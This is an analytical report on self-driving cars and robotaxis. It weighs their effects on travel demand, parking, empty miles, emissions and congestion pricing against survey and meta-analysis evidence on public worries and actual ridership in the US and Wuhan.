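The sample was also small and unusual. The researchers invited 862 households, and 88% of the adults who took part had a degree, compared with 29% in the region. Two-thirds said they couldn't wait for self-driving cars. Enthusiasts may well be the first buyers, so the result could be a fair guide to the early years but a poor one once everybody has such a car. The extra trips would then slow the roads and put some people off making them, which couldn't happen with only a few chauffeurs in Sacramento.

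*Projecting travelers into a world of self-driving vehicles* gives some support. It describes an earlier, similar pilot with 13 people in the San Francisco Bay Area, in which the chauffeured cars covered 82% more miles. Drivers of partly automated cars may already be changing their travel in a milder way. Route Fifty's *Driverless Cars Won’t Be Good for the Environment* (2022) describes interviews with 36 of them, who generally said they minded traffic less and took more long trips. Interviews can't show how much further they drove, and people who planned long trips may have chosen those cars for that reason.

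### Cars that avoid paying for parking

Instead of paying for parking downtown, a self-driving car could look for a free street space further out, go home, or keep moving until its owner called. With no driver to pay, this would cost only electricity and wear. Millard-Ball calculated how much owners would save by doing this in downtown San Francisco, where drivers who paid for parking spent an average of $2.94 an hour.

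Circling is cheapest when the car barely moves, because energy and wear depend mostly on distance. It would cost $1.98 an hour at 14 kilometres an hour, the average afternoon speed on the main downtown streets, but only $0.48 an hour at 2 kilometres an hour. Cars programmed to minimise cost would therefore head for traffic jams, and create them by gathering in the same streets. In Millard-Ball's computer simulation, each car turned into the slowest street at every junction, and fewer than 4,000 cars were enough to bring their speed below 2 kilometres an hour.

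Millard-Ball then found the cheapest option for each of 86,453 daily car trips to, from and within downtown.

| Cheapest option for an electric car | Share of trips | Extra driving per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Park as before, at no cost | 39% | None |
| Free street space | 13% | 10.3 km |
| Return home | 8% | 5.0 km |
| Circle | 40% | 2.7 km |

The average cost of parking fell from $4.66 a trip to $0.48. Cheaper parking brings more cars into town, and with a typical elasticity of −0.3 the number of trips becomes

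(0.48 / 4.66)^−0.3 = 1.98 times as large

Millard-Ball estimates 106% more driving by adding a 98% increase in trips to the 8% that detours and circling add to the average trip. Other assumptions about how people respond to parking prices and about the cost of circling give estimates from 62% to 152%.

Most of that increase doesn't depend on circling. When Millard-Ball assumed that cars would circle at normal speed, only 6% of trips involved circling, yet total driving still rose by 112% because more cars drove out to free parking. Circling matters for gridlock, but the extra driving comes mainly from people who currently leave the car at home because of the parking fee. A Seattle study that Millard-Ball cites found only 2.5% more driving when cars parked themselves further out, but it left out any new trips that cheaper parking would encourage.

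The simulation is most useful as a warning about incentives. It contained no buses, pedestrians or ordinary traffic, and the calculation of extra trips did not account for road capacity. It also assumed that garages would not change their prices as they lost customers, and that the city would do nothing. The city would soon object to a carmaker whose software deliberately blocked the streets, but circling is hard to ban because police can't easily tell a circling car from one on an errand.

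Shared fleets of self-driving cars could cut the demand for parking by up to about 90%, according to several models reviewed by Millard-Ball. The cars could also park on cheaper land further from the city centre. People who expect less parking and people who expect more traffic may both be right, because cars that would otherwise be parked may be driving instead.

### How far robotaxis drive empty

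Robotaxi companies in California must report their mileage to the state's Public Utilities Commission. Abdelhalim (2026), in *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, used these reports to track Waymo from August 2023 to December 2025. Its cars drove 86.3 million miles for 13.8 million trips and carried a passenger for 53.6% of that distance. The share rose from 36% at the start of the period and levelled off at 55 to 57% from mid-2025.

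Waymo's empty driving fell from about 5.1 miles per trip to 2.8. Its cars також drove a smaller share of their miles on the way to pickups, probably because a larger fleet has a car near most customers. The miles they drove while waiting for a request showed no clear trend. The average trip carried only 1.4 passengers.

Zoox, which runs a much smaller service, drove 56.7% of its miles empty in June 2026, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Operating activity*, a tracker of the same state filings. The share of empty miles in ordinary ride-hailing isn't much lower than Waymo's. Abdelhalim cites an estimate that Uber and Lyft drivers cover more than 40% of their miles without a paying passenger.

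What this does to traffic depends on how the passenger would otherwise have travelled. With a passenger on board for 56% of its miles, a robotaxi drives

1 / 0.56 = 1.79 miles for every mile of the passenger's trip

For each mile with a passenger, a Waymo drives 1.79 miles in total, while a ride-hailing car that is empty for 40% of its miles drives 1.67. Someone who switches from Uber to Waymo therefore adds about 7% to the driving. Someone who switches from their own car adds nearly 80%, though they also free a parking space. Someone who switches from the bus adds the full 1.79 miles for each mile they travel.

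In Streetsblog California's *Why robot driverless taxis spend as much time without passengers* (2026), the transport writer David Zipper argued that empty robotaxis thicken traffic in cities that are already congested, and that the empty miles "seem to counteract the safety claims" of the companies. They do weaken those claims, but by less than Zipper implies. Waymo's 0.71 injury crashes per million miles include its empty driving. Counting only miles with a passenger, and assuming the California share holds elsewhere, the rate is

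0.71 / 0.536 = 1.32 per million miles

which is still 66% below the human rate of 3.91.

Robotaxis are also too few to have changed traffic across California, where people drive more than 300 billion miles a year. Waymo's 86 million miles over 29 months are about 0.01% of the miles driven in the state in that time. The effect on a few busy streets in San Francisco could be far larger, and a stopped car can cause serious disruption however few miles it drives. Mission Local reported that by August 2023 the city's fire department had recorded 55 cases of self-driving cars straying into fire and emergency scenes. When a power cut put out many of San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo's cars stalled at junctions and the company suspended its service. People who saw those cars may reasonably expect self-driving cars to make congestion worse, whatever their average effect on traffic.

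### Emissions

The emissions from driving are the product of three quantities:

emissions = distance × energy per mile × emissions per unit of energy

Take a petrol car that covers 12,000 miles a year at 30 miles to the gallon. Burning a gallon releases about 8.9 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so the car emits

12,000 × (1 / 30) × 8.9 = 3,560 kilograms

Suppose self-driving cuts fuel use per mile by 20%, which raises the figure to 37.5 miles per gallon, but the owner's mileage grows by 60%, as it did in Sacramento:

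19,200 × (1 / 37.5) × 8.9 = 4,557 kilograms

Emissions rise by 28% even though the car uses 20% less fuel per mile. A 25% increase in driving, to 15,000 miles, would be enough to cancel out that saving.

Wadud and colleagues combined their estimates into four scenarios for 2050, covering all American road vehicles, including trucks. In the most optimistic, all the efficiency gains occur, travel hardly grows, and road transport uses about 45% less energy. In a middling scenario, it uses 9% less. In a third, large efficiency gains and large increases in travel cancel out. In the last, the cars save no energy per mile, people travel far more and at higher speeds, and energy use more than doubles. The researchers call this last scenario highly unlikely and don't present any of the four as a forecast. Leiby told Oak Ridge National Laboratory that energy use would fall if travel didn't grow much,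 but that they were "not sure which way it will go".

They also found that many of the savings don't require a driverless car. Partly automated cars could drive gently and follow each other closely on motorways. The risk of a large increase in travel comes mostly from full automation, which frees the driver's time and lets the car travel empty.

The scenarios cover energy use but not the third quantity, emissions per unit of energy. Halving it would cut the 4,557 kilograms in the example to 2,278, well below the original car's emissions. People who expect self-driving cars to help the environment may be thinking of battery-powered ones like Waymo's. But an ordinary driver could also buy an electric car and avoid the extra miles, so the savings from electric power are a benefit of automation only when automation causes the switch. It might cause some switches, because an owner wouldn't have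 to wait for a car that can charge itself at night, and a taxi that drives all day recovers the price of its battery sooner.

### Whether worry about traffic keeps people away

People who expect robotaxis to worsen traffic may still ride in them. The passenger gets the whole benefit of the ride, while any delay is spread across thousands of other people, who each lose a fraction of a second. One person's refusal to ride would therefore barely reduce congestion, whereas a vote on whether to allow the cars affects how many are on the streets. If people reason this way, expecting worse traffic should reduce support for allowing robotaxis more than it reduces willingness to ride in them.

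In YouGov's poll, 28% expected a negative effect on congestion, but only 10% named longer travel time as a disadvantage of taking a driverless taxi. In Schoettle and Sivak's survey, fewer than half of the British and Australian respondents expected less congestion, yet most respondents in both countries wanted the technology in their own vehicles.

Americans in the Northeast were more likely than those in the West to expect a negative effect on congestion (35% versus 25%), to say they would not ride (64% versus 47%) and to oppose local driverless taxis (61% versus 42%). The regional gaps in refusal to ride and opposition to the taxis are similar, at 17 and 19 points, which doesn't fit the expected pattern. A general dislike of self-driving cars could explain all three answers, and people in the West are also more familiar with robotaxis.

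Traffic can't be the main reason for most of the opposition in any case. Even if everybody who expected worse congestion opposed local driverless taxis, that would leave

51% − 28% = 23% of Americans

who oppose them without expecting worse traffic, or 45% of all opponents. The true share is almost certainly higher, because some of those who expect more congestion support the taxis anyway.

Research on people's intentions doesn't separate willingness to ride in self-driving cars from willingness to allow them on the road very well. *What Drives People's Willingness to Adopt Autonomous Vehicles?* (Rahman and Thill, 2023), a review of 50 studies, lists low congestion among the expected benefits relevant to willingness to use the cars, but this is little evidence of whether people would allow them. Abdelhalim cites a 2026 study of San Francisco as evidence that individual interest in robotaxis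 exceeds wider social acceptance. One would expect that gap, but traffic is only one possible cause. A better test would be to tell a random half of respondents how far robotaxis drive empty, then ask everyone whether they would ride in the cars and whether they would allow them.

### Charging for the use of roads

Drivers don't pay for the delay they cause others, so they drive more in busy places than they otherwise would. Road pricing charges them for that delay, and Millard-Ball considers it the only workable way to deal with self-driving cars that circle instead of parking. Cheap parking at the edge of the city would keep some of these cars off the streets, but it would also make driving into town cheaper and attract more trips.

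The charge would need two parts. A fee for distance alone would reward cars for crawling, and a parking fee alone would reward them for moving. Millard-Ball therefore proposes a charge for each hour a car occupies the street, parked or not, and another for distance or energy. If parking costs $4 an hour and circling $0.48, an hourly charge of

$4.00 − $0.48 = $3.52

on cars in motion would remove the reason to circle. A city could also charge extra for cars with nobody inside. At 20 cents per empty mile, a rate chosen only for illustration, Waymo's 2.8 empty miles would add 56 cents to the cost of an average trip in California. That might not reduce empty driving much, since the company already has to pay for the electricity and wear.

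Politics is the usual obstacle to congestion charges. When Millard-Ball wrote, only a few cities had them, including London, Singapore and Stockholm. New York's began in January 2025. Millard-Ball argued for charging self-driving cars before anyone owned one, when nobody would lose by it. That argument still holds for private cars, but robotaxi companies now have paying customers who would notice a higher fare.

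A charge on self-driving cars alone would be hard to justify, because a human-driven car in the same traffic delays people just as much. It would also make the safer car the more expensive one in places where Waymo's safety record holds. Charging every car avoids both problems but brings back the political problem. In Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars*, the self-driving enthusiast Brad Templeton suggested that cities instead limit how many vehicles enter a zone, since self-driving cars will obey a rule that people might break. Such a limit would require someone to decide which cars to let in.

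Road pricing also raises privacy objections. The University of Leeds suggested that it could be based on the cars' own navigation systems, which would save the cost of roadside equipment. But a government that charges by place and time needs some record of where each car went, and Londoners already have little trust in how the operating companies would handle their data. The car could calculate the bill itself and send only the total, though drivers would then find it harder to dispute a charge.

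The charge would also be hardest on people with little money, and could remove much of the cars' benefit for people who can't drive. Harb and colleagues suggest allowances for elderly people, disabled people and low-income households. Driving grew most among these groups in their experiment, so generous exemptions would leave much of the extra traffic uncharged. A city could exempt only trips with a passenger and still charge for empty ones, but empty trips made up only a small part of the increase among elderly participants.

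## Which worries weigh most

When pollsters list possible drawbacks of driverless taxis, people mostly pick malfunctions, unexpected situations and lost jobs, and few pick privacy or congestion. In studies of people's intention to use self-driving cars, the cars' usefulness ranks highest. Safety ranks high in both the polls and the studies, but the studies raise the possibility that many people avoid self-driving cars mainly because they see little to gain from them.

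### Worries ranked by how many people pick them

Worries can be ranked by percentage within one survey but not across surveys, because each percentage depends on the other options offered and on how many a person may choose. In May 2026, YouGov let Americans pick any number of disadvantages of a driverless taxi compared with one driven by a person. In June, it let Londoners pick up to three concerns in a survey for the Greater London Authority (GLA), the city's government. GLA's *Autonomous Vehicles Polling* (2026) gives the full list of London concerns.

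| Worry | Americans (any number) | Londoners (up to three) |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction or system failure | 59% | 39% |
| Job losses for drivers | 59% | 25% |
| Unexpected situations | 53% | 48% |
| No human driver or human help | 49% | 28% |
| Confusion over liability | 40% | Not offered |
| Road danger or collisions | Not offered | 41% |
| Limited ability to adjust the route | 36% | Not offered |
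| New and not yet fully tested | Not offered | 28% |
| No social interaction | 27% | Not offered |
| Less privacy, or data collection | 15% | 7% |
| Overly cautious driving | 13% | Not offered |
| Hacking | Not offered | 13% |
| Cost | Not offered | 12% |
| Longer travel time | 10% | Not offered |
| More congestion | Not offered | 6% |

Americans who named any disadvantage picked 4.3 on average, while Londoners with any concern picked 2.6 and were allowed at most three. That limit made Londoners leave out worries they held less strongly, which may be why job losses tied for first place in America but came well behind system failure in London. Americans and Londoners may also differ in what worries them.

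Safety stands out even more when people can choose only one answer. In the student survey described in *Public opinion on automated driving* (Kyriakidis, Happee and de Winter, 2015), 82% chose safety as the most influential feature, 12% chose legislation and 7% chose cost.

Kyriakidis and colleagues' own survey, from July 2014, ranked the worries differently. They analysed answers from 4,886 people in 109 countries, who rated five worries about a fully automated car with no steering wheel. Respondents worried most about hacking and misuse, followed by legal issues and safety, and least about privacy. Fear of hacking hasn't necessarily faded since then, because the two surveys differed in who answered and how. Kyriakidis and colleagues recruited respondents through a website that paid them 30 cents each; 69% were men, and their average age was 32. These respondents could also give every worry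 a high rating, whereas Londoners could pick only three.

The order of worries also changes when people think about society instead of their own ride. In the May 2026 poll, 50% of Americans expected driverless cars to have a negative effect on people's driving skill and 43% on the job market, but only 32% on road safety.

### Beliefs that go with intention to use the cars

A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, usually giving larger studies more weight. *What Matters Most* (Wiefel, 2020) pooled 51 articles on intention to use automated cars. The table gives some of the average correlations, and the dissertation *Mobility in the Advent of Autonomous Driving* (Wiefel, 2022) reports them in full. A correlation of 0 means a belief and intention are unrelated, and 1 or −1 means one perfectly predicts the other.

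| Belief or trait | Results pooled | People | Correlation with intention | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 28 | 12,886 | 0.61 | 0.48 to 0.71 |
| Approval of other people | 18 | 6,518 | 0.58 | 0.42 to 0.70 |
| Trust | 14 | 6,999 | 0.52 | 0.35 to 0.66 |
| Safety | 12 | 5,750 | 0.51 | 0.31 to 0.66 |
| Enjoyment | 7 | 3,016 | 0.47 | 0.24 to 0.65 |
| Anxiety | 4 | 2,404 | −0.45 | −0.51 to −0.38 |
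| Perceived risk | 12 | 9,445 | −0.36 | −0.52 to −0.18 |
| Cost | 5 | 4,235 | −0.22 | −0.52 to 0.14 |
| Desire for control | 4 | 1,450 | −0.12 | −0.22 to −0.01 |
| Privacy | 4 | 1,410 | 0.08 | −0.09 to 0.25 |

The intervals for usefulness and safety overlap so much that the data can't show which matters more. Privacy clearly ranks lower, and neither privacy nor cost has a correlation statistically distinguishable from zero.

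The figure for privacy may be too low, however. Some studies published only regression weights, which Wiefel converted into correlations with

correlation = 0.98 × weight (+ 0.05 if the weight is positive)

Converting a regression weight into a correlation works badly when the worry overlaps with another one in the same regression. In Sun and colleagues' Chinese survey, privacy worry had a weight of −0.10 in the regression predicting trust. The conversion formula would give a correlation of −0.10, but the actual correlation was −0.49. If any of the four privacy results came from such regressions, the true average could be well above 0.08.

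Wiefel could not pool results on liability or cybersecurity because each appeared in only one of the studies. Hacking, the top worry in the 2014 survey, had therefore hardly been tested as a predictor of intention. The analysis covered congestion only indirectly, through a measure of efficiency that includes expected time savings. That measure had a correlation of 0.53 with intention, but this figure is based on three results, none of them from the United States or Asia.

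The other meta-analyses mostly agree on which factors matter most. Gopinath and Narayanamurthy (2022), in *Early bird catches the worm! Meta-analysis of autonomous vehicles adoption*, analysed 65 studies from 58 articles and put usefulness, trust and safety among the critical factors. *What drives people to use automated vehicles?* combined 36 studies and found that trust contributed most, followed by usefulness and perceived risk, with ease of use last. For private cars, Kaye, Somoray and colleagues (2021), in *Users' acceptance of private automated vehicles*, reviewed 35 articles and found that usefulness, ease of use, trust and the approval of others were all associated with higher intention to use them. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because meta-analyses of the same subject tend to include many of the same surveys.

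People who knew more about self-driving cars had a stronger intention to use them in Wiefel's analysis (a correlation of 0.27) but a weaker intention in Kaye and colleagues' review. Giving people more information may therefore not make them more willing to use the cars.

*User acceptance of autonomous vehicles* (Chen, Slade and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these meta-analyses, combined 107 studies with 20 in-depth interviews. Usefulness and trust remained significant, while ease of use had only a weak effect. Loss of autonomy and personal control, a worry that the standard models largely miss, was also a critical influence, as was what people learn about the cars from others.

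That is compatible with the correlation of −0.12 for desire for control, because desire for control is a personality trait, whereas loss of control is something a person expects to happen in the car. Someone with little need to be in charge may still dislike being unable to stop a car that is going wrong. The polls suggest that many people feel this way, since 49% of Americans named the lack of human help as a disadvantage.

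### Usefulness, social approval and enjoyment in 17 countries

The largest recent study, *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles* (Saravanos, July 2026), also ranked usefulness first. It used answers that the EU-funded project L3Pilot had collected earlier from 18,603 drivers in 17 countries. The drivers read a description of a Level 3 car and rated statements about it from 1 to 5. The measure of intention to use the car included willingness to buy one.

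| Belief | Path coefficient for intention |
|---|---|
| Usefulness | 0.382 |
| Approval of other people | 0.331 |
| Enjoyment | 0.185 |
| Ease of use | 0.054 |
| Help and resources available | 0.028 |

Age and sex had coefficients of only −0.023 and −0.030. Polls show that women and older people are less keen on self-driving cars, but this difference may come from their beliefs about the cars rather than directly from their age or sex.

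The model accounted for 83% of the variation in intention, but this figure is high partly because the questions overlapped. Saravanos estimated how closely the measures were related after allowing for measurement error, on a scale where 1 means they can't be distinguished from the answers. Usefulness and intention scored 0.97, and usefulness and enjoyment scored 0.92, both above the usual limit of 0.90. Saravanos suggests that the answers may partly reflect a broad liking for the cars, much like the general acceptance factor, and advises caution about small differences between the coefficients.

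Other people's approval had a total effect of 0.825, by far the largest. Of this, 0.331 was direct and 0.494 came through beliefs such as those about usefulness and enjoyment. But these figures depend on the model's assumption that approval shapes the other beliefs and that none of them shapes approval. People who already like the idea may well assume their friends would too, in which case the total effect is too high.

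The study can't show that usefulness matters more than fear, because the L3Pilot data had no direct measures of worries about cost, privacy or cybersecurity, and the model had no separate score for safety or trust. The study also covered Level 3 cars, which still need a driver at the wheel, and Wiefel found that the balance between usefulness and safety depends on the kind of car.

| Kind of car | Usefulness | Safety |
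|---|---|---|
| Level 3 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Level 4 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Level 5 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Private car | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Shared car or ride | 0.62 | 0.57 |

Usefulness correlated more strongly than safety with intention to use at Level 3, but less strongly at Level 5. Each row uses only some of the studies, and the correlation for usefulness could differ between levels because the studies differed in other ways. The change for safety is more reliable, and it makes sense that safety would matter more once people have to give up control of the car. The 17-country result is therefore a poor guide to what people think of robotaxis.

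### Whether people simply see little benefit

Gopinath and Narayanamurthy concluded that the public has few incentives to accept self-driving cars. Perhaps most people who refuse just don't see what the car would do for them and aren't especially frightened. If so, lower fares or shorter waits might persuade many more of them than better crash statistics would.

The strong link between usefulness and intention supports this view, but less than it seems to, because researchers measure usefulness differently. Wiefel notes that some count safety as one of the benefits, so a person who thinks the car would crash might give it a low score for usefulness, and that fear would look like a lack of benefit. L3Pilot's measure instead leaves out one of the main benefits, free time during travel. Saravanos dropped a statement about using that time for other activities because it fitted poorly with the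 rest.

YouGov asked Americans about the advantages and disadvantages of a driverless taxi. Most named at least one advantage, while 14% said there were none and 15% weren't sure. The most common answers were no need to tip (45%) and availability at all hours (40%). Far fewer named lower cost (20%), fewer accidents (17%) or shorter travel time (7%).

In the same poll, 55% said they would not ride in a driverless car. Even if everyone who named no advantage was among them,

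55% − 14% − 15% = 26% of Americans

would both refuse to ride and see at least one advantage. They make up almost half of those who refuse (26 / 55 = 47%), and the true share is probably higher. So many people who refuse do see some benefit, though perhaps not one that matters much to them. Not having to tip is a weak reason to get into a car that one expects to break down.

In YouGov's August 2025 poll, 78% preferred a human driver at equal cost and convenience, which suggests that people are not merely indifferent to self-driving cars. Someone who saw no benefit in automation but had nothing against it would have little reason to prefer either. Some of the 78% may enjoy talking to the driver, but 34% of Americans counted having no social interaction as an advantage and only 27% as a disadvantage. Most of this preference probably comes from distrust of the car.

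Most Americans also say they are worried about the use of driverless cars. In May 2026, 33% were very worried and another 36% were somewhat worried. Women were more likely than men to be very worried (41% vs. 24%), and people aged 65 and over were more likely to be than those under 30 (47% vs. 26%). Women and older people also refuse to ride most often. But they are less enthusiastic about the cars too, so it is unclear from these figures how much of their reluctance comes from fear and how much from lack of interest.

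Lack of benefit is a more convincing explanation for not wanting to buy a self-driving car than for not wanting to ride in one. A buyer has to pay far more than a taxi passenger and may already own an adequate car. For riding, lack of benefit probably adds to the effect of fear, because a small benefit can't outweigh even a moderate worry. People who need the ride more may put up with the same worry.

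### Cost, jobs and love of driving

Cost matters to buyers. Kyriakidis and colleagues describe a March 2012 survey by the market research company J.D. Power, which asked 17,400 American vehicle owners about a feature that would drive the car for them. At first, 37% were interested in buying it, but only 20% were after hearing an estimated price of $3,000. Interest fell by almost half, though people may also have been hinting that they wanted a lower price. In Kyriakidis and colleagues' own survey, 22% said they would pay nothing extra for full automation and 5% said they would pay more than $30,000.

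A low price can attract riders. According to Rahman and Thill's review, an American study found that interest in using the cars was 41% at $3 a mile and 3% at $1. The two prices must be the wrong way round, because the passage is about how cheaper travel makes people keener. The weak pooled correlation between cost and intention may arise because questionnaires ask whether people expect the cars to be expensive, and few of them know. Cost can have a large effect once people see an actual price.

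Job losses threaten drivers rather than passengers, so, like congestion, they may affect whether people support allowing robotaxis more than whether they ride in them. The polls don't show whether people who named job losses as a worry were any less willing to ride, and none of the meta-analyses lists job losses among the main influences on people's intention to use self-driving cars.

Park, Kim and Moon (2025), in *Why do people resist AI-based autonomous cars?*, surveyed 2,000 South Koreans in July 2019 and asked them to imagine being taxi drivers. How people felt about self-driving taxis from this position helped to predict their acceptance of self-driving cars. It also affected how closely their acceptance was related to the benefits they saw in the technology. A threat to one's own livelihood may therefore change how a person weighs the benefits, but few people drive a taxi for a living.

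Love of driving mostly affects whether people would buy a self-driving car. Respondents in the 2014 survey rated manual driving 4.04 out of 5 for enjoyment and full automation 3.49, and European drivers viewed self-driving cars less favourably the more they enjoyed driving. In pooled results, Wiefel found no reliable link between liking to drive and intending to use the cars. Love of driving is also unlikely to explain why people refuse to use robotaxis, since passengers in ordinary taxis don't drive either.

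### How the worries rank

The table ranks the worries by how much they probably reduce people's willingness to ride in a robotaxi. Several would rank higher if the table were about willingness to buy self-driving cars or allow them on the road.

| Worry | Main evidence | Confidence in its place | May matter more for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Crashes, malfunctions and unexpected situations | Top of recent lists, pooled correlations | High that it matters, moderate that it comes first | Allowing |
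| 2. Little expected benefit | Pooled correlations, path models, choice at equal cost | Moderate, because it overlaps with safety and general liking | Buying |
| 3. Loss of control and human help | Lists, a meta-analysis with interviews | Moderate | Buying |
| 4. Cost | Choice experiments, interest before and after a price | Moderate for riding, high for buying | Buying |
| 5. Job losses | Lists | Low | Allowing |
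| 6. Hacking | Ratings and lists | Low | Unclear |
| 7. Liability | Lists, one study of buyers' preferences | Low for riding, moderate for buying | Buying |
| 8. Privacy | Lists, pooled correlations, experiments | Moderate that it deters few people at present | Choosing between companies |
| 9. Congestion | Lists, expected effects on traffic | Low | Allowing |
| 10. Love of driving | Surveys of drivers | Moderate | Buying |

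Most of the research relies on stated intentions and its quality is uneven, which is why none of the confidence ratings is higher. *Empirical evidence of bias in public acceptance of autonomous vehicles*, a review of such research, found that only half the studies presented their questionnaire, and that most of those questionnaires seemed biased, for instance because of leading questions. In 72% of the studies, the title and abstract were more positive than the results. Only 10% of the studies included people with disabilities, who may have the most to gain from self-driving cars.

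Hacking is the hardest worry to rank. It came first when people rated their worries in 2014, but seventh of ten when Londoners could choose only three. Researchers have rarely tested whether worrying about hacking changes whether people intend to use a self-driving car.

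## What happens when people can actually ride

Waymo gave more than 1.5 million rides in California in September 2026, yet most Americans say they wouldn't be comfortable in a driverless car. Both can be true because a few per cent of residents are enough to keep a robotaxi fleet busy. People who have ridden in the cars trust them far more than people who haven't. But many riders trusted them before their first ride, so the difference overstates how much riding changes people's opinions.

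### How many people ride

*Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses state regulator data to show that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in September, 50% more than a year earlier. Growth within 2026 was slower, as weekly rides fell from 330,400 in April to 315,000 in June and about 288,000 in July and August before the September record.

The summer dip may reflect Waymo's decision to keep its cars off freeways for more than two months, until the end of July, rather than a loss of interest among passengers. A shortage of cars can't explain it, because Waymo's cars drove 18% more miles in the third quarter than in the second but gave 3% fewer rides. The share of miles without a passenger rose from 41.1% to 47.9%. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo may have been using some cars to prepare for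 new areas.

Ride counts don't show how many different people ride. YipitData, which analyses electronic receipts, followed 268 people in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area and Phoenix who had taken up Waymo. They made 22.8 ride-hailing trips each in the first half of 2025 and 25.3 in the first half of 2026, while their Uber trips fell by 13.8%. If none of the 2025 trips were in a Waymo, and all their other ride-hailing fell as much as their Uber trips did, then in the first half of 2026 they took

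25.3 − 22.8 × (1 − 0.138) = 5.6 Waymo rides each

or about one a month. At that rate, September's rides would have needed around 1.6 million riders, equal to 4% of California's population. If the typical rider took four a month, 1% would have been enough. Some riders are also visitors from elsewhere.

Waymo competes directly with human drivers in Los Angeles County. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* reports that 5% of residents there had used a robotaxi in the previous year and 28% had used a service such as Uber or Lyft. Even if every robotaxi user also used ordinary ride-hailing, they would make up only 18% of ride-hailing customers (5 / 28), so most of those customers had not used a robotaxi that year.

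Tens of thousands of people joined waiting lists before Waymo began opening its service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). More than nine million people live in the three metropolitan areas, so even 90,000 sign-ups would be less than 1% of them. That is plenty of customers for a new fleet, but it isn't evidence of whether the other 99% would ride.

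Apollo Go, the Chinese company Baidu's robotaxi service, shows how much ridership depends on whether the cars are allowed to run. Baidu reported 3.4 million driverless rides in the last quarter of 2025 and 3.2 million in the first quarter of 2026, with a peak of more than 350,000 a week in March. On March 31, at least 100 of its cars stopped in traffic in Wuhan and stranded some of their passengers, according to the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on the company. Police reported no injuries.

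Apollo Go then stopped taking paid orders throughout Wuhan. By November some areas had reopened and the company was testing cars for a phased return, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026). Apollo Go had provided more than 20 million rides in total by February and more than 22 million by April, but Quartr's *Baidu (BIDU) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026) gives only "over 23 million" for August. Baidu's second-quarter results, published that month, included the distance its cars had driven but not the number of rides that quarter. In the third quarter, driverless orders in Shenzhen grew by about 170%, though Baidu didn't publish the number of orders or cars there.

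The slowdown is poor evidence that passengers turned against the cars, since people in Wuhan couldn't order one. Similarly, the growth in Shenzhen may mostly reflect a larger fleet.

### What a higher price reveals

Some passengers pay extra to ride without a driver. Obi, an app that compares ride-hailing prices, found that in San Francisco in spring 2025 the average Waymo ride cost about $20, while similar rides cost about $16 with Uber and $14 with Lyft. By the end of the year, the gap had narrowed to roughly $2 with Uber and $4 with Lyft. Tipping removes part of the gap, since a 20% tip brings a $16 Uber ride to about $19.

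A person who knowingly pays $4 more for a Waymo must value something about it at $4 or more on that trip. It could be the privacy, the smooth driving, or the novelty. The average resident may still need a discount. Suppose that out of 100 ride-hailing customers, 10 would pay $5 extra for a robotaxi, 20 don't care who drives, and 70 would want $5 off. The average value they put on having no driver is

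(10 × $5 + 20 × $0 − 70 × $5) / 100 = −$3

A company with enough cars for 10 of these customers can charge $5 extra and keep every car busy. Once it has enough cars for 30, it has to drop the premium to fill them. The narrowing gap in San Francisco fits this account, although Waymo may also have cut prices because of competition or lower costs.

People who have ridden in robotaxis are not typical of the public. In one scenario in J.D. Power's *Robotaxis vs. Rideshare Vehicles*, 77% of them would choose a robotaxi over a car with a driver at equal cost. When YouGov asked Americans in general, 78% chose the human driver.

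People may also accept robotaxis for some purposes but not others. In 2026, J.D. Power found that 54% of consumers highly trusted self-driving vehicles to pick up food, but only 31% highly trusted them to transport children.

### What the Wuhan survey found

Respondents to Cai and Wang's survey in Wuhan were much more favourable than those in American polls. Eighty per cent were willing to try a robotaxi, 59% planned to use one regularly, and 66% trusted the technology to be reliable. Cai and Wang describe their respondents as "actual users", but 40% of them had never ridden in a robotaxi.

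The researchers handed out questionnaires at more than 40 robotaxi pick-up points in October 2024 and ran an online survey in March 2025. They kept 336 responses after removing incomplete or hurried ones. People at a pick-up point are more likely than most to want a ride. More than 80% of the sample were aged 20 to 39, and 63% had a university degree. Only about 20% of the ride-hailing drivers approached, who saw the robotaxis as competitors, responded, compared with about half of the other people approached.

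Asking about willingness to try makes little sense for the 60% who had already ridden. But even if all of them said yes, at least half of the people who hadn't ridden (20% of the sample) must have said yes too. That share is well above the 32% of Americans who wanted a ride in YouGov's May 2026 poll.

Low fares probably helped. Cai and Wang put Apollo Go's heavily subsidised fares at roughly a third of taxi fares, although the discount must have varied, since a 4.7-kilometre trip in their example from the survey cost 10.42 yuan by robotaxi and 12 yuan by taxi. In the survey, 36% of respondents agreed that they would keep using robotaxis often if fares matched or slightly exceeded those of taxis, and 34% disagreed. People's plans to use a cheap service regularly are therefore weak evidence that they prefer a car without a driver.

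Respondents also ranked a robotaxi, a taxi, public transport and a private car for ten realistic trips. About half put the robotaxi first for at least five of them. Cai and Wang then tried to explain these choices with a path model and concluded that "cost sensitivity" (a coefficient of 0.79) and intention to use robotaxis (0.29) mattered most.

The data don't support that conclusion. A t-value compares an estimate with its margin of error, and usually has to reach about 2 before researchers treat an effect as real. The t-values here were 0.44 and 0.42. The label "cost sensitivity" is also misleading, because the statement that contributed most to the score was about continuing to ride at taxi-level fares. People with high scores were less sensitive to price, so it makes sense that they chose the robotaxi more often.

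Sixty-six per cent of respondents agreed that robotaxis were safe, and 65% trusted the technology to handle their data securely. In London, only 17% had at least a fair amount of trust in how the operating companies would handle personal data, but they were asked before the service there had begun, and people in the UK are much warier of the cars.

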